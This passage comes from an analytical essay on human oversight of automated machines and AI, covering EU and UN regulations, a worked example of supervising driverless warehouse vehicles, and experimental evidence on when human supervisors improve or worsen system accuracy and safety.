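| Machinery Regulation | Alerts to a supervisor who can stop the machine remotely | The supervisor |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Warnings to a driver who is not engaged | The driver |
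| UN rules on automated driving | A safety case, then monitoring in use | The manufacturer's staff and the authorities |

The UN rules on automated driving are the most realistic of these about human reaction times, because they rely on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence rather than on a person to prevent a crash that is seconds away. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls them the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

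The details of the drafting will matter too. An amendment proposed in May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to a person's gaze being directed to the area relevant to the driving task. If a carmaker checks only gaze direction, a driver looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen could pass, as happened in the test of Ford's camera. The proposal would also require image recordings from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, which would help investigators.

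The EU also regulates the approval of fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains that a remote operator may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator if it is safe, but may not drive the vehicle. This rule would allow remote assistance like Waymo's but not remote driving like Tesla's in Austin, even at 10 mph.

### An example: a driverless warehouse vehicle

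Suppose a company wants to use 20 driverless vehicles, each travelling at up to 2 metres per second, to carry pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A camera system based on machine learning detects people and triggers a protective stop. The system is therefore a safety component, and it is high-risk if the vehicle needs outside assessment. Because the vehicles never use public roads, they count as machinery, and the manufacturer must follow the Machinery Regulation, with the requirements of Article 14 added by 2028. The figures below are invented for illustration.

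The Act requires a stop function, but the designer must first decide which dangers a person can respond to in time. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second. Its supervisor takes five seconds to notice an alert and three to decide, and the stop signal takes half a second to reach the vehicle. The vehicle travels 17 metres in that time and another metre while braking. If the onboard system reacts in 0.2 seconds, it stops the vehicle within 1.4 metres. The vehicle must therefore protect pedestrians by itself, and the supervisor's stop is for slower problems, such as a leaning load or a vehicle that keeps returning to a blocked aisle.

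Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that act without a person, systems that a person supervises and can interrupt, decisions that need a person's approval, and limits that people set in advance. The warehouse needs all four. The protective stop acts alone, the supervisor watches normal driving, restarting after a collision needs approval, and managers set the speed limit for each aisle.

To monitor the vehicles and interpret what they do, the supervisor needs an interface with a map of their positions and planned routes. An alert should give the reason for a stop, such as "person detected" or "camera dirty", because the two require different responses. The interface should also show when a vehicle has lost its connection.

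Pressing stop should brake the vehicle under control and keep the load supported, because dropping a pallet would be unsafe. The vehicle should also stop if it loses contact with the supervisor, preferably where it won't block a fire exit. As with an industrial robot, restarting should require a separate command. If the cameras cannot show that the area is clear, someone has to check it in person first.

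If each of 20 vehicles sends two alerts an hour and each alert takes a minute to resolve, a single supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If alerts arrive at random, two out of three would arrive while the supervisor was busy. With a second supervisor, about one in six would arrive while both were busy. Articles 14 and 26 do not specify how many supervisors the company needs, but a manufacturer could set a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor in its instructions.

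Supervisors should learn what the vehicles fail to detect, and practise stopping them until they can do it without searching the screen. They also need to know that nobody will penalise them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, or they may hesitate to use their authority.

The company could test its supervisors by staging 60 unannounced faults during ordinary shifts and recording how many they handle within 30 seconds. If they handle all 60 in time, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate for faults like these is below about 5 per cent. It should also count unnecessary stops and include the end of night shifts, when people are most likely to miss something.

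### The standards are late

EU product laws usually set a general aim and leave the measurable details to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A standard for Article 14 could specify how many staged faults an overseer must catch and how quickly, much as the robot standards specify how far a machine must be from a person.

The European Union cited the late arrival of the AI Act's standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also asked for new standards that would let companies satisfy the Act and other product laws together. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on any standards the EU has recognised for the AI Act, though this helps only once the Act's standards exist.

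International documents offer some guidance in the meantime. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, which deals with whether people can observe an AI system, take control of it and verify that this works. Another, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers adding conventional safety functions to AI-controlled equipment. This suits the warehouse vehicle because a simple laser scanner can trigger a stop even if the AI misidentifies a person. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has also written a guide to applying Article 14. None of these documents gives companies the legal certainty of a recognised European standard.

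### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, gave the best-known argument against such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to wrong outputs and sometimes overrule correct ones. Requiring oversight then makes flawed systems seem acceptable, because officials and the public assume that somebody will catch the errors. It also shifts the blame from those who built or bought the system to a front-line worker who could not have corrected it.

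Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms, such as to inform bail or benefits decisions, but the argument applies well to Uber's crash in Tempe. The company relied on a test driver as the last safeguard, and only the driver was convicted. The argument is weaker for a parked robot or a warehouse vehicle that stops by itself, because a person has time to look and think.

The AI Act gives some protection against the first harm. It requires human oversight in addition to accuracy, robustness and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully offer a human supervisor in place of a system that works. Whether this holds in practice will depend on how strictly authorities check the other requirements. Article 26 addresses the second harm by placing the duty on the organisation rather than the individual overseer, so its omission from the machinery rules is unfortunate.

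Green proposes institutional oversight as a remedy. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm's use. Vehicle approval already includes part of this, since a manufacturer must persuade an outside authority before sale. The new UN safety case strengthens that check, but the public has little say when a carmaker writes the safety case and specialists read it.

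Another response is to specify what an overseer needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The 737 MAX hand wheel did not give pilots enough causal power. A tired supervisor on a night shift may lack self-control in this sense, and one whose bonus depends on output may have the wrong intentions.

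These conditions go further than Article 14, which covers power and knowledge in some detail but contains little on fatigue or incentives. An employer who finds that one of them cannot be met should not rely on the overseer. However, the conditions have no thresholds, so an employer could claim that a supervisor has "enough" power without measuring anything. The missing standards leave the same problem.

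Gaube and colleagues respond by dividing oversight into at least three layers. They add compliance overseers, who enforce legal and contractual obligations, to the people who watch in real time and the engineers who later change the software. In the warehouse, a supervisor might stop one vehicle, an engineer might notice that the fleet brakes late near a particular doorway, and a safety officer might suspend all the vehicles until the manufacturer has fixed the fault.

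This reply is the most persuasive for fast machines, partly because it makes it harder to blame the supervisor for a fault that the engineer had the data to find. The danger is that people at each layer of oversight assume that those at another are watching. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to assign each task explicitly, and they accept that researchers do not yet understand when oversight is effective.

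### No evidence yet on injuries

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the EU is requiring oversight with no evidence that it works. This is correct about the legal duty, since no evaluation links Article 14 to fewer injuries, and none could yet, because no provider has had to comply with it. The objection is too sweeping when applied to oversight in general, whose success varies with the task and the time available.

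From August 2028, some hospitals will be using devices designed to meet Article 14 while others use older, exempt models of the same kind. Researchers may eventually be able to compare injuries per hour of use between the two groups, but the newer devices will also have better sensors and software, and hospitals that buy them may differ from those that do not. To provide a baseline, manufacturers and hospitals would need to start recording hours of use, interventions and injuries before 2028.

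## Controlled experiments: when adding a person makes a system safer

Until injury records can show whether the EU's oversight duty works, the best evidence on whether a human supervisor helps comes from controlled experiments. These have mostly measured the accuracy of answers, and hardly ever injuries, but they show how often people correct a machine's mistakes and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones.

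### How good a supervisor has to be

Suppose a machine gets a fraction *e* of its actions wrong. A supervisor catches a fraction *d* of those errors and wrongly overrides a fraction *f* of the correct actions. If a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm, supervision helps only when

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents and the right side is the harm the supervisor causes.

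If a machine errs once in 1,000 actions (*e* = 0.001) and a supervisor catches 70 per cent of the errors (*d* = 0.7), then in a million actions the machine makes 1,000 errors and the supervisor corrects 700. The other 999,000 actions are correct, and the supervisor must wrongly override fewer than 700 of them, or about 0.07 per cent, for the system to be safer with the supervisor than without. A supervisor who overrode 1 per cent of them would cause 9,990 errors while preventing 700.

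Better detection barely relaxes this limit. Even a supervisor who caught every error could override only 0.1 per cent of the correct actions. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, the limit becomes ten times as strict. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious doesn't avoid the limit, because they will catch more errors but also overrule more correct actions.

In other words, more than half of the supervisor's overrides must be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this for yes-or-no decisions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that the machine is more accurate than the person, and that the final decision follows any answer the two agree on. The pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree and the final decision follows the person.

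Whether a supervisor makes a system safer can depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a wrong override, the supervisor in the example can overrule up to 7 per cent of correct actions and still do more good than harm. A factory loses a few seconds of production when a worker stops a robot unnecessarily, so workers should stop it whenever they are in doubt. Drivers' overrides need to be right much more often, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway can kill someone.

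The formula also assumes that catching an error prevents all its harm, but a driver who brakes late may only make the crash less severe. It assumes that the machine is equally reliable with or without a supervisor, which is false if the developer removes an automatic safeguard because someone is watching, as Uber did before the Tempe crash. The most doubtful assumption is that *d* stays the same as *e* falls, because people check a machine less when it rarely fails.

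### More automation helps until it fails

Human factors researchers call one version of this problem the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others that pooled 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better in routine conditions and reported less workload, but when the automation failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what was going on.

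The 2014 analysis measured these trends with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down, across nine. These correlations show the direction and consistency of the effects, but not how many errors people made.

The penalty looked much larger, at −0.90, when the automation went from presenting information to choosing the action. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, which is too few to establish that this step is a danger point. If the result holds up, it would be a good reason to prefer a collision warning to a system that steers, at least where the driver has to be the backup.

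Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong test. The automation helped operators follow procedures and kept working throughout. The failure was a stuck valve in the plant, which good automation might well make easier to handle. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation.

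The first objection is convincing, but it removes one piece of evidence against the lumberjack effect without adding any for it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to professionals in real workplaces "remains an open issue".

### Can a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

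In October 2026 the same researchers released a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. The differences below are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
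| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 results |

AI therefore usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The intervals for the 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap a good deal, so the wider gap in 2026 may not reflect a real change. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the loss might be disappearing. The 2026 result is evidence against that, but AI agents did the searching and data extraction for it, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

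The averages hide a useful finding from 2024, that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

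| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who knew birds could tell when the AI had misidentified one, but those who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews were also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. They introduced more errors into its answers than they corrected.

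Adding an expert doesn't guarantee a gain. Campagner and colleagues examined seven sets of clinical decisions in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Clinicians using the AI did better than either alone in three of the seven. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were not right often enough for the combination to beat the AI. The clearest success, a gain of about 3 per cent, came from 21 endoscopists judging 504 video clips with a real AI tool, whereas several of the other studies only simulated one.

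The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* is a large counterexample, covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and models make different errors, which can cancel out. These groups pooled separate opinions, so no single person could veto a correct answer. Pooling works well for diagnosis, but it is too slow for the decisions a car makes while driving.

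### Explanations and confidence scores

The most popular remedy is to give people more information about the machine, so that they overrule it in the right cases. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis links explanations to a larger improvement over people working alone, but it does not report that they helped the person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone. The studies that used explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

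*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a case in which adding a person made a system less accurate. A lie-detection model was right about 90 per cent of the time, and participants could see its accuracy and confidence, but they overruled it so often that their own accuracy was 76 per cent. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so almost any override was likely to make the judgment worse.

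Knowing how reliable a system is may not be enough to use it well. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a fraud-detection task with a system that highlighted important information. They told some participants that it was 100, 90 or 80 per cent reliable and told the rest nothing. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. Second-guessing a system that is 90 per cent reliable is reasonable only if the user can recognise when it is wrong.

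For physical plant, the more relevant evidence comes from experiments on displays that show what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment did not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures. Driving automation is more like the second kind, so a better dashboard may help less than designers expect.

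Giving people a smaller job looks more promising. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a method in which the system decides alone when it has only one plausible answer, and otherwise gives a person a shortlist to choose from. On some tasks, this made the person and system together more accurate. The person never sees the cases the system decides alone, which limits wrong overrides but also means that nobody catches the system's mistakes in those cases. Similarly, the 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

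### Practice with failures and spells of manual work

Letting people experience a system's failures in training seems to make them check its output more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the problem of people checking too little. Car buyers would get such practice only if carmakers or driving schools provided it.

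A simple warning may have some of the same effect. In a simulated hiring task, people who were told about the system's errors checked its advice more, but reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more. If that holds for driving, a manual that explains when the car will fail to brake should do more good than one that repeats that the driver is responsible.

Adaptive automation moves work between the person and the machine as conditions change. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, they missed many of the automation's failures. Some participants then had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly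 more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

A car could similarly ask its driver to steer for ten minutes on an easy stretch of road. This is one of the better ideas for keeping people attentive because it addresses boredom directly, but results from people watching gauges in a laboratory may not apply to tired people driving home. The handovers might also cause crashes.

### Takeover warnings in driving simulators

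In a typical takeover experiment, the simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else. The car then gives a warning a fixed number of seconds, called the lead time, before it would reach an obstacle. The response time runs from the warning until the participant brakes, steers or otherwise takes control.

Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, compared giving drivers five and seven seconds' warning before they had to take control. With five seconds, drivers decided faster but generally drove worse. A quick response can therefore indicate a worse takeover, and a carmaker that reported only response times would make the shorter warning look better.

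*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. Drivers who had already taken over in the same experiment were quicker, so the results may underestimate response times for drivers who have not had to take over in months.

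A five-second warning leaves a driver little room for delay, as a simple calculation shows. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car needs to start braking hard at least 1.7 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who brakes three seconds after the warning stops in time, but one who brakes after four seconds hits the obstacle at about 65 kilometres per hour. With a seven-second warning, both drivers would stop in time.

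The response time also covers only the first action. People can grab a wheel long before they understand the traffic around them, so the three-second average doesn't really conflict with the 27 seconds that Saghafian and colleagues cite for recovering from a secondary task. Three seconds may be enough for an emergency stop in a straight line, but a driver who has to choose a gap in the next lane needs much longer.

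All of these experiments assume that the car can detect when the driver needs to take over. Neither of the Fords in the BlueCruise crashes detected the stopped vehicle ahead in time to request a takeover, so a longer lead time would have made no difference.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The largest experiment in this section, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant did more sums correctly or repaid more of a loan. The experiment measured discrimination, not physical safety.

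The researchers assigned 460 people to work alone, 474 to work with advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to work with advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Even when an AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This was still enough for the generic AI to turn a mild preference for women into a preference for men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce bias by nationality.

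The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The conclusion is justified, and the reason for it also matters for autonomous machines. Supervisors in the study overruled the good system about as often as the bad one, so their overrides gave little indication of which system was at fault.

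The overrides also cost most of them money. Participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who had its advice earned no more than those who worked without it. The size of that loss is uncertain, because Gaudeul and colleagues trained the systems on the same applicants they later graded and did not test them on separate data.

### From the laboratory to the control room

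The biggest obstacle to applying these results to dangerous machines is that real failures are rare. At one error per 1,000 actions, researchers would have to watch 50,000 decisions to see about 50 errors, so in experiments they make the machine fail much more often.

The same supervisor can reduce errors in one system and add them in another, depending on how often the machine errs. A hypothetical supervisor catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of correct actions. Paired with an AI that is wrong 27 per cent of the time, like the one in the hotel and bird tasks, this supervisor would correct about 19 answers in every 100 and spoil seven. With a machine that errs once in 1,000 actions, the supervisor would correct an average of 0.7 actions in every 1,000 and spoil about 100. In practice, people intervene less when a machine seldom fails, but they also notice fewer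 of its errors, and we cannot predict from laboratory results which change will be larger.

Trained staff may do considerably better than volunteers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a child-welfare hotline whose staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, some of the displayed scores were wrong. The staff were more likely to overrule a wrong score than a correct one, and they followed up around 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest displayed risk.

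This is encouraging because the staff were doing their real job, with children's safety at stake. They also had their own information from the call and the case records, which good supervisors need. A driver looking through the windscreen has such information too, but a remote agent who sees only what the car's cameras send has much less. The study could show that the staff's decisions tracked the correct scores, but not that fewer children came to harm.

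Most experiments are also too short to show how years of supervising affect a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI for long periods erodes the skills people need to oversee it. It is a position paper about software agents and reports no new experiment, but Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators, and it is hard to see why AI would be an exception. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, doubting that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. This seems too pessimistic, because experiments can still cheaply rule out bad ideas, such as a five-second warning for a driver who needs ten.

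The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on whether the machine can operate alone. A Level 2 car cannot legally or safely drive itself, so its makers should compare a driver using the system with a driver who has no assistance or only emergency braking. For a driverless taxi, the right comparison is the software alone, because the company can choose whether to let a remote agent overrule it.

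### Confidence, comfort and glances

Many studies of oversight measure how people feel about it, but those feelings can be unrelated to safety or move in the opposite direction. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that relied on surveys of its supervisors would have overestimated how much the interface helped.

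Satisfaction still matters, because bored or resentful supervisors are unlikely to stay alert. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clear role, some insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and a way to contribute something of their own. Their suggestions are sensible, but the workshops did not test whether an interface built on them would help people catch more marking errors.

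In driving research, workload and glances are more closely tied to safety than opinions are, but they are still indirect evidence. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on both as mixed, with glances away from the road increasing markedly in some studies but not in others. Even consistent results would not establish an effect on safety without evidence linking glances to crashes. That link should not be assumed, because in the month-long study of Autopilot drivers, alerts escalated less often as the drivers' attention declined.
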